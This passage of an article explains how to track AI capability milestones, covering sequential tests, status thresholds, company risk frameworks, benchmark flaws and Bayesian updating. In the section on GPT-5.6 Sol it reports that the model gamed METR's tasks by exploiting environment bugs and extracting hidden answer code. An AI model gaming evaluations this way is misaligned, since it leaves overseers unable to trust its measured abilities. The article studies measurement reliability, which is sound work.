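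The CVE-Bench results also show that a small difference in scores can separate two statuses. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, 87%. OpenAI had judged the predecessor too inconsistent for its High level of cyber capability, but judged the new model consistent enough. It ran 34 challenges three times each, for a total of 102 attempts, so the gap is about three attempts, which chance could easily produce. OpenAI may have had better evidence of greater consistency from elsewhere, but these two scores are weak grounds for classifying the models differently.

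### Repeated tests and Wald's rule for stopping

If a test wrongly passes a weak model 5% of the time and twenty weak models take it, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the results are independent. Trackers face this problem constantly, because companies keep releasing models and each model comes with many test results. A tracker who searches every week for a pass will eventually find one.

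One remedy is a stricter test. If each of the twenty has a 0.25% chance of a false pass, the overall chance falls to about 5%. Requiring the same model to pass a second test has the same effect, since 5% of 5% is 0.25%. The second test needs new questions, though, because a model that passed the first time thanks to answers leaked into its training data will pass the same questions again.

Testers who control the attempts can also set a rule in advance for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out such a rule during the Second World War. A tester chooses two rival hypotheses, for example that the model completes the defended range in 60% of attempts or in only 30%, and keeps a running likelihood ratio that starts at 1. Each success doubles the ratio, because a success is twice as probable at 60% as at 30%. Each failure multiplies it by about 0.57, because a failure has a probability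 of 40% under the first hypothesis and 70% under the second.

Let α be the acceptable chance of upgrading a model whose true rate is 30%, and β the acceptable chance of rejecting one whose true rate is 60%. The test's upper boundary is (1 − β)/α and its lower boundary is β/(1 − α). If α is 5% and β is 10%, the boundaries are 0.90/0.05 = 18 and 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105. The tester upgrades when the total reaches 18, rejects the claim when it falls to 0.105, and otherwise makes another attempt.

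The boundary of 18 follows from the error rates. The sequences of results that end in an upgrade have a combined probability of 90% if the model is good. Each of them is at least 18 times less probable if the model is weak, so together they have a probability of about 5% at most in that case. (The figures are approximate because the total usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing exactly on it.)

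Five successes in a row bring the total to 32 and end the test. Six successes and four failures give about 6.8, and three successes and seven failures give about 0.16. In both cases the tester would continue, unless the total had crossed a boundary earlier. Seven successes in ten attempts would be enough for an upgrade. The test in this example takes about a dozen attempts on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 25.

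Wald's rule has demanding assumptions. The tester must fix both hypotheses beforehand, and a model with a true success rate of 45% fits neither and could end up on either side. The attempts must be independent and have the same chance of success throughout, so nobody can improve the harness halfway. The tester must also count every attempt, which a tracker who relies on published results can't do, because a company may publish only its successes. Such a tracker can still set two boundaries and leave the status unchanged between them, but shouldn't claim error rates of 5% and 10%.

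### When a status should fall

Using the same threshold for upgrades and downgrades makes a status unstable. Suppose the hospital upgrades whenever the probability is above 20% and downgrades whenever it is below. Monthly estimates of 18%, 22%, 19%, 23% and 17% would change its working assumption four times, although the evidence barely changed. Each time, the hospital would buy or cancel security services.

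The cost rule can take this into account. Let S be the cost of changing the status at all. An upgrade is now worthwhile only when (1 − p) × C_false + S is less than p × C_missed, and a downgrade only when p × C_missed + S is less than (1 − p) × C_false. The two thresholds are therefore

- upgrade when p > (C_false + S) / (C_false + C_missed);
- downgrade when p < (C_false − S) / (C_false + C_missed).

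If a false upgrade carries a loss of 1, a missed one a loss of 4 and each change of status a loss of 0.5, the hospital should upgrade above 30% and downgrade below 10%. None of the five monthly estimates would then change the status. The drawback is that at a probability of 20%, the status depends on what it was before. A reader who sees only the label can't tell which status the tracker would have chosen with no earlier status, which is another reason to publish the probability.

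A tracker can also require a change to last before it revises a verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* marks as Wrong the essay's prediction that open-source AI would fade, because the best open models are only about three to six months behind the leading private ones. The verdict goes back to Open if the gap grows past roughly 18 months for two generations of models in a row, so one unusually good private model wouldn't be enough. This makes the verdict more stable but slower to reflect a real change, which would have to last another whole generation.

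Some events, such as a correction to the evidence, should change a status immediately, whatever the gap between the thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally included a chart of scores on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Anthropic replaced it with scores on non-public questions and disclosed that the model had trained on the public ones. Anyone who had upgraded a status because of the first chart should have reversed the upgrade and then judged the new scores separately. A smaller correction, to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, changed one test's stated token budget from one million to unlimited. The model's score would still count towards a milestone about skill, but perhaps no longer towards one with a cost limit.

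Corrections can also raise a status. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that METR's 80% time horizon for coding was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the forecasters originally graphed. That graph contained an error, and the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a correct trajectory from the same model. A tracker would have to move the prediction from Late to On pace with no new evidence about AI.

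A failed replication should force a downgrade only if it was a fair test. If a model's true success rate is 30%, a second laboratory will see no successes about a third of the time with three attempts, but only about 3% of the time with ten. A fair test therefore needs enough attempts, as well as the same model and a harness at least as good as the original. If a replication meets these conditions and has no successes, the tracker should stop counting the first result until somebody explains the difference.

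A passed deadline leaves the least room for judgment. After 30 June 2027, the defended simulation must change from Open to Met, Not met or Undecidable. The person tracking it may think success is now very close and may start a new entry with a later date, but changing the date on the old entry would make a missed forecast look like a pending one.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

AI companies set thresholds for their own models, and trackers often cite the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these thresholds as predefined notions of risk that indicate when further action is necessary. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards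 before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* rated that model below High for cybersecurity, but OpenAI expected models to reach High soon. High means that a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI tested for this using the puzzles, CVE-Bench and a simulated network, and set a "canary" threshold on each. GPT-5.3-Codex, which followed in February 2026, was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI considers passing them "necessary but not sufficient" for High, partly because the simulated network had no active defences. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule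 that out.

In the terms of the table above, OpenAI changed its working assumption and left the outcome open. Fortune (2026) reported the company's caveat about definitive evidence, but also a post in which Sam Altman, its chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Someone who read only the post would mistake OpenAI's precaution for a finding that the model had reached that level.

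OpenAI made its next major upgrade in two steps. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model does meet the Critical threshold.

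The evidence had improved in the meantime. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI was worried that the model had seen the material in training. OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than the previous model. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found other unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

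This is far stronger evidence than a failure to rule something out, but the designation still involves judgment. One way to meet OpenAI's definition is to develop attacks of all severity levels on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's examples cover browser software and one operating system. It may be right to infer "many" from these examples, but a tracker should record that as an inference.

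Anthropic uses different levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. Later it writes that it has "conservatively treated" earlier, weaker models as having them, and then that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the threshold. A tracker could mark the threshold as Met, Treat as met or Open, depending on which statement it used.

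The test results are also mixed. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On image-based virology questions, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.22. On a third kind of test, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but even the lower level of concern requires all ten. Anthropic doubts that this test predicts real success well and plans to drop it.

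Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, mainly because experts found it weak at coming up with new ideas, strategic judgment and estimating its own accuracy. Of the three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it zero. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the finding depends on perhaps fewer than ten experts and that no outside body checked it. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability, because human participants had an estimated two to ten times more resources.

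A finding of "not crossed" can also weaken when the tests behind it become too easy. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* describes this happening with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. On one task, the threshold for concern was a 100-fold speedup, and the model achieved 427-fold with an experimental harness. Anthropic's conclusion that the model was below the next level of autonomy then rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

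The wording of CB-2 has also changed. In the earlier version, which *CB Threat Models* reproduces, a model had to significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic considers the newer wording a clarification. But the newer version is harder to meet in one way, because a model could help a team significantly without replacing a rare specialist, and easier in another, because it no longer mentions damage far beyond past catastrophes. A tracker should record which version each verdict used, because "not crossed" verdicts from April and September may be based on different criteria.

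### Precautionary upgrades as evidence

If missing a dangerous capability would be much worse than imposing unnecessary safeguards, a company should act well before it is sure the capability exists. OpenAI restricted work on Astra more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical. If it had waited, some of the work would have continued under weaker controls.

Some capabilities are also impossible to demonstrate safely. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that no company can ethically test whether its model could help someone make and use a new biological weapon. A company would need evidence close to a complete demonstration to show that a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold, but it can show that the model hasn't by naming one step where it is weak or untested. This favours a finding of "not crossed", even when everyone involved is honest.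 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 but still restricted access to some of its biology capabilities.

The objection is that a precautionary label carries much less information about the model. As a made-up example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a capability. If the company gives the High label to 95% of models that have the capability and 50% of those that don't, the label has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 and raises the outsider's probability to about 45%. Under a strict standard, which gives the label to 70% of capable models and 5% of the others, the ratio is 14 and the probability rises to about 86%. A missing label is more informative under the lenient standard, however, and would lower the outsider's probability from 30% to about 4%.

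Precaution can also reduce how much evidence a company publishes. Anthropic says that once safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. It treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 partly because the model is generally more capable than earlier ones it had already treated that way. Each such decision is reasonable, but a series of them can extend a label from model to model without anyone establishing that the label fit the first one. Astra is a counterexample, because more demanding tests followed its precautionary status within weeks.

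*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies commit in advance to intermediate triggers based on measurements, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct it. OpenAI's canary thresholds already work somewhat like this. These triggers would make precautionary labels more informative, because an outsider who knows the trigger learns something definite when a model reaches it, even if it is unclear whether the model has reached the final threshold.

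A tracker of the hacking claim should therefore have recorded the February decision on GPT-5.3-Codex as "OpenAI treats the model as High", along with the three test results, and left the outcome Open. The test results can change the tracker's probability, but the label should add little because OpenAI based it largely on the same tests.

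## Deciding whether a result counts as evidence

The tests behind a company's label can also mislead. A score depends not only on the model but also on the test version, harness, budget and scoring rule. Changing any of these four can push the score past a threshold even if the model stays the same. A result should therefore pass the checks below before the tracker changes a milestone's status, even if the tracker expected that result.

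| Check | A result fails if | What the tracker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Test version | The threshold refers to a different version | Convert the score, if enough systems have taken both versions |
| Harness and budget | The tools, attempts or tokens differ from those in the milestone or in earlier results | Record the score in a separate series |
| Scoring | The report doesn't explain how scorers treated cheating or faulty questions | Use the lowest score that a reasonable rule would give |
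| Source | Only the developer ran the test | Record the score as the developer's claim and wait for an outside test |
| Contamination | The model may have trained on the questions or answers | Wait for a result on new questions |
| Human baseline | The milestone compares AI with people, but too few suitable people took the test | Use the score only to compare models |

How much a flawed result counts as evidence depends on whether the flaw raises or lowers the score. Cheating and contamination raise scores, while a weak harness or grading that rejects correct answers lowers them. A success with a weak harness is therefore still good evidence of ability, but a failure with one is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

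A result can become much weaker evidence if the tracker even suspects that the model trained on the test answers. Suppose a score has a 60% chance of appearing if a claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 6. The tracker then learns there is a 30% chance that the model trained on the answers, in which case it would get such a score 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true. The two probabilities become 69% and 34%, and the ratio falls to about 2.

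### An audit of the public record

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public data. He found that the data couldn't support the forecast without strong extra assumptions, so he audited the data instead. His record stops at 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections. He checked whether the quantities forecasters relate to each other exist for the same systems, whether new versions of a test keep the old scale, and how many independent sources supply the numbers.

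Many forecasts relate training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, to a measure of ability such as METR's time horizon. Only 7 of the 62 systems have both figures. Of the 27 closed systems, which outsiders can't download, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. All 35 open systems have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. A trend line fitted to those seven systems would leave out the newest closed models and all the open ones. It also couldn't separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms or data.

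The sources are concentrated too. METR's time-horizon programme supplies 52 (73%) of the 71 quantitative events that Costa considers substantive. He measures concentration by summing the squares of each source's share, which gives 0.542. That is the concentration 1.85 equally large sources would have, although 16 sources appear in the record. METR's measurements share tasks, scoring and statistical methods, so one mistake could affect all of them.

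The 73% probably overstates METR's dominance. Costa's record has both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 systems, which would account for all 52 of METR's events. If each system counted once, METR's share would be 26 of 45, or 58%. Costa also classes 76% of the events, or 54, as laboratory releases. At least 35 of these must be METR's, because only 19 events come from outside METR, so the 76% is not the share that AI companies publish about themselves.

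Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he chose the 62 systems partly because they had the data he wanted to analyse. His percentages therefore describe his sample and can't be read as estimates for AI testing in general. The gaps between compute and horizon data are still a problem for anyone extending a trend from one to the other.

### What a new version does to an old threshold

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its first suite of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 instead of 14 that take people at least eight hours. METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. Although the models hadn't changed, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because the horizons of newer models mostly rose and those of older ones fell, the doubling time since 2023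 shortened from 165 to 131 days. This means growth is 26% faster, though METR calls it 20% more rapid progress, which is about how much the doubling time shortened.

Costa compared the two versions using seven systems that METR had measured on both. He fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and got a slope of 1.206. If the slope were 1, every horizon would change by the same percentage, and a tracker could convert an old threshold by multiplying it by a constant. At 1.206, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling could correspond to an increase of anywhere from about 2.0-fold to 2.6-fold.

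Suppose a tracker had set a threshold of eight hours on the old version. The seven models in METR's January table have a geometric mean horizon of about 50 minutes on both versions. A line through that point with a slope of 1.206 converts eight hours on the old version to about twelve on the new one. Keeping the threshold at eight hours after the change would lower it to about 5.6 hours on the old scale, so the tracker could declare the milestone met too early. Across Costa's interval, the converted threshold ranges from 8 to 18.5 hours.

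Even this range may be misleading, because the slope depends heavily on two early versions of GPT-4. A fit to METR's January table gives a slope of 1.26 with all seven models but only 1.03 without those two. (METR corrected its measurements in March, which may be why Costa's figure is slightly different.) Costa also refitted the slope leaving out one system at a time, and it stayed between 1.13 and 1.28. But this check can't show the combined effect of the two GPT-4 versions, because removing one leaves the other in place.

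The five newer models' horizons rose by an average of 23%, which would turn an eight-hour threshold on the old version into about ten hours on the new one. These models are probably a better guide to a threshold of several hours than GPT-4 is. But the conversion is still an extrapolation, because the best of the five had a horizon of less than five hours on the old version.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can greatly change its horizon on METR's scale, which may be why the GPT-4 estimates moved so much. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is also much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both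 are tenfold increases, so milestones spaced at equal multiples are not necessarily equal steps in difficulty.

### How scoring gave GPT-5.6 Sol three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

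| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model would miss a 24-hour milestone if cheating attempts count as failures, but would pass it by a wide margin if they are excluded or count as successes. Counting them as failures assumes that the model would have failed without cheating, which may understate its ability. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

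A tracker who specified METR's standard rule in advance would record 11.3 hours and leave the milestone open. A tracker without such a rule could use the lowest reasonable score to avoid a false upgrade. But the interval for that score still includes 24 hours, so the test hasn't shown that the model falls short either.

The problem affects more than one model. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs initially counted as successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours. That figure is second-hand, but if it is right, a 60% success rate before review would fall to about 50%, enough to change whether many milestones count as met.

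The evaluation also shows that an outside test isn't always fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. A tracker can still count the result as an outside measurement, but should record the approval requirement alongside the quality of the evidence.

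### Harnesses and elicitation

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which a system has to work out what to do. People can solve all of them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model during a long task.

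The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other companies' models. The 99.9% result is also real and would count towards a milestone that allowed any harness, as the draft criteria for the defended simulation do. But a chart that used the Standard harness for older models and the Provider Adapter for Astra would show 37 points of progress that came from the software around the model.

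A correction factor can't always make scores comparable after a change of testing software. When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes. The confidence intervals are wide, so some of this is chance, but METR did find that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software. Adjusting every score by the same percentage would therefore make some comparisons worse.

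Testers may also fail to elicit a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute gained nearly 10 percentage points in a scaffold experiment, enough to move a model from just below a pass mark to just above it. It also compared minimal harnesses on SWE-bench with the best that outside developers had built, and the gap in success rates reached almost 40% in late 2024. Historically, even the newest model with a minimal harness did worse than the previous generation's best agent, although the gap has recently narrowed.

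This is a good reason to distrust a quick verdict of "not met". Anyone tracking a prediction should check how much effort the testers made and whether more tokens or attempts were still improving the score when they stopped. The institute warns that its results may underestimate what models can do.

### Faulty questions and tests with no room left

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench that it had helped establish. It audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

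The two faults affect scores in opposite directions. Faulty test cases could make a model fail up to 16% of the problems even if all its solutions were correct, which would limit its score to about 84%, slightly below the 85% that *AI 2027* forecast. A model that had memorized the expected solutions could still pass those problems, so near the top of the scale, a higher score might reflect more memorization instead of better programming. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement but later withdrew that recommendation too, so a tracker who had moved a milestone to it on OpenAI's advice would have had to move the milestone again.

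A test can also have too few difficult tasks to measure the best models reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Estimates well below 16 hours are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few tasks long enough to separate the best models, so success or failure on a handful of them can change the estimate substantially.

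The human baseline is also weakest for the longest tasks. METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt a task and averages the times of those who succeed. In version 1.1, it had such times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates were all double the true times, the longest horizons would be roughly double what they should be. Even the measured times come from people who had never seen the project. METR thinks professionals would be faster in their own jobs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do two hours of an experienced employee's work.

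Even when a model solves nearly every task in a test, the result can show whether it has passed a low milestone. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how well Astra does without writing out its reasoning. Because Astra solved nearly everything in the suite, its time horizon could only be estimated as a range, from 8 minutes to 1 hour. The researchers had earlier predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would be about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The whole range lies above 7 minutes, so Astra has probably passed the first milestone years early, but the range extends both below and above 30 minutes, so it may or may not have passed the second.

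METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November update, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer, along with open-ended work that no program can score. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. These additions should make the suite harder to exhaust, but they also change what it measures. A horizon that relies partly on human judgment isn't directly comparable with one based almost entirely on automatically scored tasks.

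### Company figures and unreleased models

Some of the most relevant data exists only inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated at two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Benchmarks can't measure how agents perform in a company's daily work, so a tracker shouldn't ignore these figures. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and the tasks may have changed between March and October.

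*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that employees may have given the agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved. This could matter a lot, because the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. In an extreme case, if an agent's work went from only this kind of coding to 60% coding and 40% monitoring, its success rate would rise from 25% to 47% without it getting better at either. A shift that large is unlikely, but OpenAI could rule it out by publishing the trend for a fixed mix of tasks.

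The bias could also go the other way, since employees tend to give better agents harder work. This weakens Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate progress. He points out that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. He is probably right that real work is messier than a benchmark and that AI does worse at it. But if employees assigned harder tasks during those months, the slow growth would partly reflect their choices. The data is better evidence of how useful agents are now than of how quickly they are improving.

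Estimates of AI progress can also depend on whether they include unreleased models. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

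The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models change the interpretation as well as the number. They make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, which one could still argue from the public models alone.

Unreleased models are relevant to a claim about the best AI anywhere, but a claim about public models needs a separate series. Mixing the two can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose models usually come out four months after training ends, and the index rises by 14 points a year. If older models are plotted at their release dates and the newest at the date its training ended, the newest will be almost 5 points above the trend even if progress is steady. A tracker should therefore date all the models in a series the same way.

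METR had unusual access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. According to Infobae, METR itself says the public has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. METR also gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration, to allow for doubts about the index. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and they should barely change a tracker's probability for a claim about AI progress at Anthropic. The reviewed index could change it more, but with a lower rating for evidence quality than a test that others can repeat.

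Companies may also publish the same measurement without making their numbers comparable. OpenAI has proposed that developers share their models' perplexity, which measures how much probability a model gives to the actual next words in a text. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but notes that the result depends on the text and on how each model divides words into tokens. Perplexity also doesn't capture what a model gains after its initial training. On OpenAI's own chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, despite nearly three years of progress between them. Perplexity could still help track one part of one company's work.

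### When a benchmark dies

A benchmark can become useless because models solve all of it, its answers leak or its owner stops running it. If a milestone depends on such a benchmark, the tracker can link the milestone to a newer benchmark or close it as undecidable. A prediction about the score itself, such as "A model scores 90% on SWE-bench Verified", is an exception because it can still come true as written, even if the score is no longer a good measure of programming ability.

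Linking two tests requires systems that have been scored on both. Costa recommends choosing systems from across the old test's range of scores and from different model families, and accounting for uncertainty in both tests. Seven systems are too few. He estimates that METR would have needed about 31, with the same noise and spread of scores, to have an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10%. It is best to link the tests before the old one disappears, because old models can become unavailable too. METR couldn't rerun some of its earlier models because they were no longer publicly available.

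The conversion method also has to be fixed beforehand. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 with raw percentages, 1.98 with their logarithms and 0.98 with the logarithms of the odds. Only the last slope, which is close to 1, suggests a simple shift between the tests. Log-odds are a natural fit for percentages because they allow for the limits at 0 and 100, but Costa warns that this doesn't make them the only correct choice. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning and offers different answer options, so no formula can guarantee that the two tests measure the same ability.

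Linking scores between METR's suites stops being useful at the eight-hour threshold on the old suite. A new model with a 12-hour horizon on version 1.1 would pass if the five newer models are the right guide, be borderline with Costa's central slope, and fall short at the upper end of his interval. A tracker who wants to be sure would need a score above 18.5 hours, but METR considers version 1.1 unreliable above 16. The tracker should then close the old milestone as undecidable and open a new one for the current suite, choosing the threshold before checking which models would pass it.

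## Revising a probability as evidence arrives

Once a result has passed these checks, the tracker uses Bayes' rule to update the probability, by multiplying the current odds by the likelihood ratio.

For example, a tracker might give a 30% chance that an AI system will beat a defended cyber range by 31 March 2027, which is odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. An evaluator then reports that a new model has completed a shorter defended exercise. The tracker thinks such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if the prediction is true and a 15% chance if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The new odds are (0.30/0.70) × 4 ≈ 1.71, and the new probability is 1.71/2.71, or about 63%.

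The same report would have moved other trackers by different amounts. Someone at 90% would go to 97%, and someone at 2% would go to about 7.5%. A change in percentage points is therefore a poor measure of how strong the evidence was. Odds also make it easy to undo an update. If a later result has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, the tracker goes back to exactly 30%, and the order of the two results makes no difference. (The running total in Wald's stopping rule is the same calculation, with boundaries that the tester fixes in advance.)

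### Two reports of one result

A newspaper now covers the evaluator's report. If the tracker treats the article as new evidence with its own ratio of 4, the odds rise to 6.9 and the probability to 87%. The extra 24 points come from counting one result twice. This mistake is easy to make with AI news. For example, the Indian Express and Infobae both covered METR's review of Anthropic's internal data, but a tracker who read both articles learned of only one review.

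The likelihood ratio for a second piece of evidence must be conditional on the first. If the first is a report and the second is a newspaper article about it, the tracker should compare how probable the article was, given the report, if the claim is true and if it is false. A newspaper is about equally likely to cover the report either way, so the ratio is about 1 and the probability stays at about 63%.

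Many pieces of evidence are only partly dependent on each other. Suppose a second laboratory runs the same exercise and the model succeeds again. If the claim is false, the first success probably had an unusual cause, such as a fault in the exercise or a leaked solution, which would also help the model in the second laboratory. The tracker might therefore put the chance of a second success at 80% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is only 1.6, which raises the probability to 73%.

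The practical solution is to group the evidence by what produced it, give each group one ratio, and multiply only those ratios. In the invented example below, the tracker's five items fall into three groups.

| Group | Items in it | Ratio for the group |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's run | Its report, a newspaper article and a post by the developer | 4 |
| The second laboratory's run of the same exercise | Its report | 1.6, given the first run |
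| A public benchmark | The developer's announcement of a record score | 1.1 |

The combined likelihood ratio is about 7, which raises the tracker's probability from 30% to 75%. A tracker who gave each of the first four items a ratio of 4 would reach 99%.

The starting probability can also reflect earlier evidence. A tracker who chose 30% in October 2026 already knew that Mythos Preview had completed both of the UK AI Security Institute's ranges in May. If a magazine describes that achievement in November, the tracker shouldn't update on it, because the 30% already takes it into account.

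### Estimating a ratio without frequencies

There are too few past cases to calculate how likely a result would be if AI were about to beat a defended network, and how likely if it weren't. The tracker has to estimate both probabilities by judgment, and should write them down before the result arrives because memory is unreliable afterwards. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many political experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had, as Collins recounts in *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book of that name.

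The probability of the result if the claim is false needs more attention, because a tracker who believes the claim may never think about it. The tracker can estimate it by listing other ways the result could occur, such as a generous harness, a lucky run or an easy target, and giving each a rough probability.

Some people find it easier to say what they would believe after each result. The data page for the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* project uses the example of Eve, who gives a 3% chance of "AI doom" and a 15% chance that a cybersecurity breach kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. Her probability of doom would still be 3% after such a breach, so the question has no information value for her. If she had said 6% instead, her odds would have roughly doubled, implying a likelihood ratio of about 2.

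An obvious objection is that the tracker invents the numbers. Bayes' rule can make a guess look like a measurement, and a tracker who wants a particular answer can choose a ratio that produces it. Writing the ratio down early makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The ratio of 4 in the example is also sensitive to the estimates behind it. If the probability of the report is anywhere from 50% to 70% when the claim is true, and from 10% to 25% when it is false, the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 7, and the new probability anywhere from 46% to 75%.

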